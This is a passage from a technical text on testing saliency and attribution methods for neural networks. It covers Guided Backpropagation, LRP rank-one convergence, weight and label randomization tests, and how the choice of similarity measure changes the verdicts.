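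The effect needs a filter with both positive and negative weights, because a filter with only positive weights never switches off on a positive image. Random filters almost always have both. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, only one 3-by-3 filter in 256 has nine weights of the same sign. A single filter also misses some edges. For example, the filter above gives a gradient of 1 everywhere if the brightness steps down from 5 to 1.

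On this small network, Adebayo and colleagues' maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all looked like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle might hold for stacked layers. It can't hold in general for the plain gradient, since its maps did change on Inception v3. The pooling step probably explains the difference. The small network sums its units, which gives each one a weight of +1, so every backward signal is positive. In a network with random upper layers, about half of the signals are negative, and the patterns of different filters tend to cancel. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative signals, which prevents this cancellation.

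### Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what is left when the cancellation stops. They compared the gradient with Guided Backpropagation and its predecessor DeconvNet. As Simonyan and colleagues had shown, DeconvNet matches the gradient except at the ReLU layers. With $a$ for a unit's activation and $R$ for the arriving signal, the three methods pass on the following:

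| Method | Signal passed on |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\mathbf{1}[a > 0]\,R$ |
| DeconvNet | $\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\,R$ |
| Guided Backpropagation | $\mathbf{1}[a > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\,R$ |

Their basic model has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Consider one patch $y$ of the image. Filter $w_i$ responds to it if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and the response enters the class score with weight $v_i$. Up to scaling, the patch's contribution to the map is

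$$m(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

where $h(v) = v$ for the gradient and $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$ for Guided Backpropagation. Because the $v_i$ are independent of the $w_i$, the average over many filters approaches a product of two expectations:

$$m(y) \approx \mathbb{E}[h(v)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\, w\big] = \mathbb{E}[h(v)] \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

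The second factor points along $y$ because the active filters all lie on $y$'s side of the space, and their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel. The average of many active random filters is therefore close to a scaled copy of the patch. The first factor determines whether this copy reaches the map. For the gradient, it is $\mathbb{E}[v] = 0$, which leaves only noise. For Guided Backpropagation, it is $\mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)] = c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive, so the map consists of the image's patches in their original positions. Each pixel's value is scaled by a factor that depends on its surroundings. The result doesn't depend on the class, so every class gets the same map.

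The number of filters needed to copy a picture well grows with the number of inputs per filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that networks with filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three color channels need at most about a thousand filters to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit receives far more inputs, all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat with a random convolutional network of 256 filters, but produced noise with a fully connected network of 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the picture reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

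DeconvNet on the basic model also returns noise. It lacks the condition $a > 0$, so the filters on the far side of $y$ cancel those on the near side. Max-pooling mostly restores the condition. A pooling layer keeps the largest output in each small window and sends the backward signal only to the unit that produced it, which is nearly always active. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer, the cat appeared in the DeconvNet map too. The unit with the largest output is not always active, which may be why DeconvNet maps have an odd texture.

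Training changes the map, but the map still doesn't explain the class. The weight vectors of trained filters no longer point in all directions, and filters in the lowest layer respond mostly to edges. Patches that activate few filters drop out of the map, so a trained VGG-16 network returns a partial copy of the image, with outlines and little background. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. More of the background disappeared as they loaded more convolutional layers. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

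This fits the corrected result for Guided Backpropagation, whose map changes only when randomization reaches the lower layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM has the same partial copy because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation.

Nie and colleagues' argument for trained networks is less rigorous than their theorem. They observed that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had weights with very similar histograms, and inferred that every unit there has nearly the same backward map. Similar histograms don't prove this, since two units can have the same set of weights attached to different inputs. Their experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, switching between two random classes changed the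 gradient map far more than it changed the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps. They also altered a panda photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a similar result for random weights that are equally likely to point in any direction, so the weights need not be normally distributed. The proof also covers RectGrad, which passes a signal only where activation times signal exceeds a threshold, and versions of LRP that discard negative contributions. On VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring gave maps as close to the input as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are more likely to point along the diagonals,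 gave a poorer match.

### Positive-only rules and rank-one matrices

Sixt and colleagues found a different reason why the upper layers can lose their influence. It applies most directly to a variant of LRP known as LRP-α1β0 or the $z^+$ rule. In ordinary LRP, the contributions $z_{ij}$ that set each unit's share of relevance may be negative. The $z^+$ rule counts positive contributions only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j, \qquad z^+ = \max(z, 0)$$

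For a given image, each layer's shares form a matrix $Z^+_l$ with no negative entries. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices, applied to the relevance vector $r_L$ at the output:

$$E(x) = Z^+_1 Z^+_2 \cdots Z^+_L\, r_L$$

Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Relevance that starts on the first output unit becomes (0.7, 0.3) one layer down, and relevance that starts on the second becomes (0.4, 0.6). After two layers the results are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). After five they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the choice of output unit, which stands for the class, makes almost no difference.

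The product is approaching a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\gamma^{\mathsf T}$, and for any vector $v$

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\mathsf T} v) = \lambda c$$

where $\lambda$ is a number. Whatever arrives from above, the result is the same pattern $c$, rescaled and perhaps with its sign reversed. Software normally rescales maps for display, so a viewer would see no difference beyond the sign. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the last layer did sometimes flip the sign of the entire map. They therefore also compared each original map with the inverted one and kept the higher similarity.

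Their theorem states that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a non-negative combination of the old ones, which stays inside the cone they span, so the angle never grows. Under the theorem's conditions, it shrinks to zero. Negative entries break the argument because a combination with negative weights can leave the cone.

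Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues multiplied together random non-negative matrices whose sizes matched the layers of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical up to rounding error. Convolutions slow convergence across the image because a small filter mixes only neighboring positions. Filters of 1 × 1 pixel do not mix positions, so the columns align only within each position.

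### Which methods converged

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by placing random relevance vectors at an upper layer, sending them back through the network and computing the cosine similarity between the results. A value of 1 means two unrelated starting points produced the same pattern. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small CIFAR-10 images.

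| Method | Treatment of negative values | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | Keeps them | None |
| DeepLIFT | Lets positive and negative relevance turn into each other | None |
| DeepLIFT without this exchange | Keeps the two apart | Among the fastest |
| LRP-α1β0 | Discards negative contributions | Among the fastest |
| LRP-α2β1 | Gives them half the weight of positive ones | Yes |
| LRP-α5β4 | Gives them four fifths of the weight | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
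| PatternAttribution | Multiplies weights by estimated signal directions | Slower, still exponential |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Filter the backward signal at each ReLU | Yes |

Apart from LRP-α5β4 on VGG-16, the converging methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. LRP-α1β0 exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. The same conclusion applies to Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which also use the $z^+$ rule. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that filter the signal at each ReLU, because their backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for why these methods' maps survive random weights. The theorem also doesn't cover PatternAttribution, where the explanation rests on measurements of a single set of estimated directions.

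DeepLIFT is the clearest evidence that negative values matter. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight converts one into the other as relevance propagates back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the method converged as their theory predicted. The basic LRP rule also avoids convergence, because in ReLU networks without bias terms it is equivalent to gradient times input, but it still multiplies by the image.

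The converging methods also produced very similar maps for different classes. Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

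Composite LRP is meant to restore the difference by using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomization mainly changes the brightness of whole regions in its maps, while the detail within each region stays the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the image.

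Zheng and colleagues dispute that convergence to rank one is the whole explanation. They argue that if it were, no change to the top layers could alter the map. When they set most of the weights in a trained VGG-16 to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. They propose that randomizing the weights doesn't change the map because random weights still have no preferred direction, and that deleting weights destroys this property. The experiment shows that these maps can respond to some changes in the weights. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, which excludes matrices with zero or perpendicular columns, because weights this sparse may be close to that excluded case. Their theory has the advantage of covering Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad as well as the $z^+$ rule. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy still uses Guided Backpropagation as the example of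 a method that fails these checks because of its modified backward rule.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that users had not widely noticed the problem because they had no correct map for comparison and could easily blame the network for a strange one. The standard image collections also show one class of object per picture, so a map that ignores the class can still highlight the right object. The problem may do little harm in some applications. Their example is using LRP-α1β0 to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where low-level local features are enough to predict the disease and the scan contains no evidence for a competing class.

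## Where the weight randomization test misleads

A map can stay similar after weight randomization because the method ignores most of the weights, as the positive-only LRP rules do. But some similarity may be correct, and a map can also change for reasons that don't show the method is good.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly under weight randomization, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. Binder and colleagues ran the occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. They replaced the 30 small regions that each map scored highest, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy, and measured how far the class probability fell.

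The conflict doesn't prove that the randomization test is at fault. On photographs of a single object, a map that ignores the class can still find regions whose removal makes the prediction worse. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion produces implausible images and that the result depends on how one fills the occluded regions. Their two explanations for the conflict matter more than the conflict itself, because both can be checked separately.

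### Noise passes for sensitivity

If a trained and a randomized network give dissimilar maps, the method may have responded to the new weights, or both maps may simply be noisy. In the SSIM formula, only the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ compares the two patterns point by point. Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

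$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

Two independent noise maps have zero covariance, so a method that outputs pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between two maps.

Partial noise helps too. Suppose that a method's map is the sum of a fixed pattern copied from the image, with variance $V_P$, and noise that changes with the weights, with variance $V_N$. The correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomized network is

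$$\frac{V_P}{V_P + V_N}$$

If a method's attribution map shows the same pattern before and after the weights are randomized, the correlation between the two maps is 1, and the method fails the test. If each map also contains independent noise with four times the variance of the pattern, the correlation drops to 0.2, and the method appears to pass even though only noise was added. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could give gradient-based methods this advantage.

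Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed averaging the noise away before comparing the maps. With $g_i$ for random noise added to the input, their smoothed test computes

$$s_k^{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{sim}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i;\theta),\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i;\theta^{(k)})\right)$$

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested this on ImageNet with seven attribution methods in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. With 50 noisy copies per image, the SSIM of the gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ version of LRP barely changed. So noise had indeed made the gradient-based methods look better on the randomization test than they should have.

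Averaging over 50 copies reduced the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using more copies changed little. The noise that this averaging can remove therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of that difference.

Smoothing also changes the method under test, so the smoothed test of the gradient is a test of SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, and that someone who uses the plain gradient will see the noise.

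### What random upper layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues' other explanation concerns the randomization itself. Halfway through the cascade, the network has the form

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which still have their trained weights, and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then $g \circ \phi$ can't respond to it either, whatever the weights of $g$. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps should share their blank regions.

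They should probably share some of their bright regions as well. Consider one unit in the lowest random layer. It receives $n_L$ strong inputs and $n_S$ weak ones, and every strong input is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The unit's new weights are normally distributed around zero. If the strong inputs together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the weak inputs contribute at least as much is no more than

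$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For two groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6 percent. So the parts of the image that activated the trained lower layers are likely to dominate the random layers' output too.

The theorem covers only a single unit, so Binder and colleagues rely on experiments to study whole networks. They kept the layers of a trained VGG-16 up to layer 12, drew five sets of random weights for the layers above, and computed LRP maps. Facial features, hats and the outline of a fish stood out before and after randomization, while grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed faint. A map of the activations at layer 12, computed without the layers above, was faint in much the same regions.

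Residual networks preserve even more, because each block adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input. Randomizing one convolution therefore affects only the part that the block adds. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the model's behavior had changed only partly.

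This is a good defense against a test that randomizes one layer at a time, but a weaker one against the cascade, which starts at the output layer. Hedström and colleagues found that the accuracy of both VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.1 percent, the level of guessing, as soon as they randomized that layer. The lower layers still determine which regions are active, but not which regions count toward "junco". A faithful method may keep highlighting the bird, but it should reassign the evidence within it. The argument therefore justifies some similarity in the sizes of the scores, but not a map that stays the same or looks the same for every class.

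Binder and colleagues still agree that a change in the model should change its explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out the pixels that $\phi$ ignores, or the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer apply to every network in the same way.

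Another option is to randomize the lowest layer first, which destroys the strong activations at the start. Hedström and colleagues compared this with starting at the top. Maps from every method changed more when randomization started at the bottom, including those from Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected under top-down randomization. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

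The reversed order solves one problem but hides a known fault of Guided Backpropagation, which is that its map doesn't depend on the upper layers. If the lowest layer is already random, the map has changed before the test reaches the layers that the method ignores. To find this fault, an experimenter still has to randomize the upper layers while the lower ones are intact.

### Measuring disorder instead of similarity

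Hedström et al.'s other repair avoids both the order of the layers and the similarity measure. Their "efficient" test computes just two maps, one for the trained network and one for a fully randomized copy, and compares how disordered the scores are in each. It sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins by value (they used 100) and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

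where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative increase,

$$q = \frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}}) - \xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

With four bins, a trained network's map might have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over the bins, the entropy is 1.39 and $q$ is 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network's decisions are less clear, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

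Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. They also included a control that assigns random scores, and in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it.

These rankings deserve caution because the histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moves every highlight from the bird to the sky but leaves the set of scores the same, $q$ is 0, even though the map has changed as much as a user could want. A random network may also respond so little to its input that a faithful map is blank. A perfectly constant map has zero entropy, so it gets $q = -1$, the worst possible score, despite being correct. The nearly constant maps of the randomized weather model Aurora suggest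 that this case is realistic.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three versions of the test were. They disturbed the inputs or the weights and checked whether slight noise left the results unchanged and heavy noise changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. In 16 comparisons, the entropy version came first nine times, the smoothed version seven times and the original never. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and the smoothed version was less reliable than the original in four of the comparisons. These scores only measure consistency, and a test can consistently measure the wrong thing. The entropy version takes little compute and is a reasonable extra check, but it can't replace the original because it measures something different.

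### Tasks in which two models deserve similar maps

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A trained network should base its prediction on the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so the two networks' attribution maps may look alike even if the method is faithful to both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this undermines the 2018 verdicts. They suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, because its photographs tend to show one centered object.

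They express the objection as a causal graph. The task $T$ determines both the trained model $M_T$ and the kind of image $X$ that the experimenter feeds it, and the map $S$ depends on the image and the model. They call the task a confounder and propose averaging the effect of training over several tasks in which the same image could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

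where $M'$ is the random network. The original test uses only one natural task per image. "Confounder" is arguably the wrong word, since the experimenter chooses which model to use and compares the two maps on the same image. The task does not create a false effect here; it determines how large the true effect can be. The practical point survives this correction: if the chosen task leaves two models little room to differ, similar maps are weak evidence against the method.

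Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of what a random one responds to:

| Images | What the network had to learn | What the correct map highlights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether the digit is whole | Evidence about the missing half |
| MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | In one version the added shape, in the other the digit | Only the object that decides the label |
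| Pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon | The class of the picture that belongs to a fixed group of five classes | Only that picture |

The networks for digits and shapes reached 99 percent accuracy, and a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the picture pairs reached about 77 percent. Yona and Greenfeld compared the plain gradient with Guided Backpropagation because the gradient had passed the 2018 test and Guided Backpropagation had failed it. Both methods passed on these tasks. For the espresso and the baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a ResNet-18 with random weights and from a pretrained one without fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

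The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, so it relies on the kind of visual judgment that the randomization test was supposed to replace. But it is easy to see whether a map highlights one picture or two. The maps disprove the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, a claim Adebayo and colleagues had already withdrawn.

The test with paired pictures does not show that Guided Backpropagation's map depends on the upper layers or on the class. According to Nie and colleagues, the convolutional layers determine which parts of the image drop out of the map, and fine-tuning can change those layers. Baboons never affect the label in the paired pictures, so the network can learn to suppress them early on, and the map will then leave them out. A harder test would give one network an image with two objects that are both possible labels, and compute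 a map for each. Guided Backpropagation did poorly when Selvaraju and colleagues tried this with a photograph of a cat and a dog.

Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they suspect that a careful version of the test is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They would rather compare methods on one task at a time, using artificial tasks with known answers.

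### The measure can decide the verdict

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, report a case in which two standard measures give opposite results. They split a trained ReLU network into two networks that have no negative weights and whose difference equals the original. SplitLRP, one of their new attribution methods, applies LRP to this pair. They tested it on VGG-16 with 566 ImageNet photographs, randomizing the last three fully connected layers. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after randomization, so lower values mean more change. The SplitLRP row covers four versions of the method.

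| Method | Rank correlation (signed) | Histograms of gradients | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| DeconvNet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |

SplitLRP gets the worst possible result by rank correlation, and Integrated Gradients does well. But every version of SplitLRP changed more by SSIM than Integrated Gradients did. DeepLIFT changed the least of any method in the table by SSIM, but it was one of the more sensitive methods by rank correlation.

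A simple change of scale can produce the SplitLRP result. Suppose that randomization multiplies every score by $\lambda$ and does nothing else. The ranks stay the same, so the rank correlation is 1. If the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are negligible, SSIM becomes

$$\left(\frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda^2}\right)^2$$

which is 0.48 for $\lambda = 2.5$. SSIM treats the brighter map as a different one, although both rank every pixel identically. A network without negative weights is also where one would expect Sixt and colleagues' convergence to a fixed pattern, which changes only in scale. Zimmermann and Loho themselves conclude that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive to these layers, and they blame the signals that grow out of control when no weight is negative. The rank correlation gives the right verdict here.

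SSIM can also overstate similarity. In a window where both maps are nearly uniform, the variances are small compared with $c_2$, so the bound $c_2/(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)$ is close to 1 and two faint, unrelated patterns count as similar. This may be why DeepLIFT, whose maps are often faint over large areas, has a high SSIM despite its low rank correlation.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness. It compares the directions of two lists of scores without subtracting their averages, so any two maps with only positive, nearly equal scores look alike. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, describes a small medical image classifier that produces such maps as part of its prediction. It divides the image into 196 patches, gives each patch an evidence score for each class, and averages the evidence to get the class score. For display, it converts the evidence $e_i$ into positive numbers that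 sum to 1:

$$A_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{196} \exp(e_j)}$$

If the evidence is normally distributed across patches with standard deviation $\sigma$, two unrelated maps of this kind have an expected cosine similarity of about $e^{-\sigma^2}$, or 0.96 for $\sigma = 0.2$. Someone who saw only the cosine would conclude that randomizing the weights had barely changed the map, even though the top tenths of the two maps would share only about 10 percent of their patches, as expected by chance.

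Angelakis reports several measures of whether compression to 8-bit arithmetic alters the maps. Across 3,600 pairs, the cosine similarity was 0.99996, the rank correlation 0.994 and the overlap of the top tenth 0.969. The maps hardly changed by any of these measures, but the cosine shows almost no difference at all. For weight randomization, which is meant to change the maps a lot, the overlap and the rank correlation are far more informative.

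The contrast that Kokhlikyan and colleagues found between photographs and text also depends partly on the choice of measure. Their main comparison used SSIM for the photographs and cosine similarity for the text. The median rank correlation was close to zero for both. The contrast is real, but it concerns spatial outlines, which text doesn't have.

A single text example also gives a much noisier result than a single image. If two rankings of $n$ items are unrelated, their rank correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. This is 0.41 for seven words, so a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. For an image with 50,000 independent pixels, it is 0.004. This fits Kokhlikyan and colleagues' observation that rank correlations varied more for text than for images. A test on text therefore needs many sentences to show that an attribution map stays similar after the weights are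 randomized.

### How alike are the maps of two random networks?

A correlation of 0.3 between the maps of a trained and a randomized network may be high or low, depending on how similar two random networks' maps are for the same image. In Sundararajan and Taly's simulation on MNIST digits, the correlation between two random networks' maps was 0.42, so 0.3 would be low there.

A simple model shows how much this second number matters. Let every map be the sum of a pattern that comes from the image and a part that depends on the weights, with no correlation between the parts. The pattern accounts for a share $t$ of the variance in the trained network's map and a share $s$ in a random network's map. The expected correlations are then

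$$r_{\text{trained, random}} = \sqrt{t\,s}, \qquad r_{\text{random, random}} = s$$

and therefore

$$t = \frac{(r_{\text{trained, random}})^2}{r_{\text{random, random}}}$$

When the trained–random correlation is 0.3, the image pattern makes up 10 percent of the trained map if two random networks' maps correlate at 0.9, but 90 percent if they correlate at 0.1. The usual test gives 0.3 in both cases. In the second case, the value is low because the random networks' maps are noisy, which hides that the trained map is mostly a picture of the input.

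*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general statistical case for such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that research on neural networks is prone to similar false discoveries. It demonstrates this by running 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT with random weights. Several components of the network's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$.

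A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers another case harder, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. Attribution maps are vulnerable to this problem because a random network's map can inherit the image's structure. The 2018 calibration against noise did not account for that inherited structure.

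The remedy is to analyze many random networks in the same way as the trained one and see whether the trained one stands out. For example, one could compute the maps of one trained and 20 random networks for a set of images, and calculate each network's average similarity to the other 20. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to have the lowest average. The probability that the trained one does so by luck is 1/21, or 0.048. In general, with $B$ random networks the smallest possible $p$-value is

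$$\frac{1}{B+1}$$

so 20 are just enough for the conventional threshold. None of them needs training, and the cost is one more map per network and image. The average over the whole set of images should be the only thing tested, since a separate test for every image would repeat the salmon's mistake.

This comparison usually catches the program that uses the weights only to seed a random number generator, even though that program passes the ordinary test. The program's maps for the 21 networks are unrelated to one another, so the trained network's map doesn't tend to stand out.

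A map that stands out from those of random networks has still passed only a weak test. Guided Backpropagation would probably pass it on VGG-16, because training changes how much of the background its map keeps. That would correctly show that training affects the map, but not whether the map explains the chosen class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends matching the comparison to the claim. Randomizing only one block of the network tests whether the map depends on that block. Comparing against partly trained networks or networks trained on shuffled labels is a stricter test than comparing against random ones, because those networks have also learned something from the images.

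## Randomizing the training labels

The label randomization test compares a normally trained network with one that has learned from the same images but with meaningless labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the correctly labeled images.
2. Shuffle the training labels, so that every image stays the same but receives the label of a random image.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture until it reproduces the shuffled labels.
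4. Compute both networks' attribution maps for the same test images and compare them.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They trained the second network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images. On test images, it did no better than guessing.

Shuffling the labels breaks the relation between images and labels but leaves the images and the number of images per class unchanged. With ten classes, about a tenth of the labels stay correct by chance. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a network trained on these diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps don't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

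Randomizing the weights can't isolate the relation between images and labels, because it also erases everything the network learned about images in general. A method that responded to trained filters, whatever the labels were, would pass the weight randomization test but fail the label randomization test.

### How a network fits meaningless labels

The test depends on the ability of neural networks to fit training data with random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with true and with random labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

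| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

An Inception v3 network even reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes.

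Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and only $2n + d$ parameters can assign any values to $n$ different images of $d$ pixels. One such network is

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \,\max(a \cdot x - b_j,\; 0)$$

We can choose a direction $a$ for which the numbers $a \cdot x_i$ all differ, number the images in increasing order of $a \cdot x_i$, and place each threshold $b_j$ between $a \cdot x_{j-1}$ and $a \cdot x_j$. Unit $j$ is then off for every image before the $j$th and on for the $j$th. So we can set $w_1$ to give the first image its value, then $w_2$ to correct the second image without changing the first, and so on. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, this takes 120,784 parameters. The fully connected network of Adebayo and colleagues had about 5.7 million.

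Training probably doesn't find this solution, but the solution shows what a correct map of a memorizing network can look like. The gradient of $c$ is $a$ times the sum of the active $w_j$, so every image has the same gradient map up to scale and sign. If $a$ is a random direction, that map is noise. Gradient times input is the same noise multiplied by the image, so on a black background it has the shape of the digit.

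### The maps for digits and clothing

For a handwritten 0, Adebayo and colleagues found that shuffling the training labels substantially changed the gradient and SmoothGrad maps. The Grad-CAM map also changed and broke into separate patches. The Guided Backpropagation map changed visibly too, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores changed sign in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but the 0 remained easy to recognize. The results on Fashion MNIST were similar.

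The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM as passing the test and the other methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, as failing. It concludes that any method that multiplies its scores by the input is "strange", and notes that the test conflicts with the theoretical case for completeness.

That verdict is too harsh on Integrated Gradients. With a black reference input, black pixels score zero for any network, so only pixels in the digit can have nonzero scores. Changing the network should change how the scores are distributed within the digit, including their signs, and the signs did change. However, a map that clearly shows a 0 can still mislead a viewer.

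As in their weight test, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that multiplying by $x - x'$ makes Integrated Gradients maps resemble the input. For a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, the maps with this factor kept the structure of the input, while those without it looked random.

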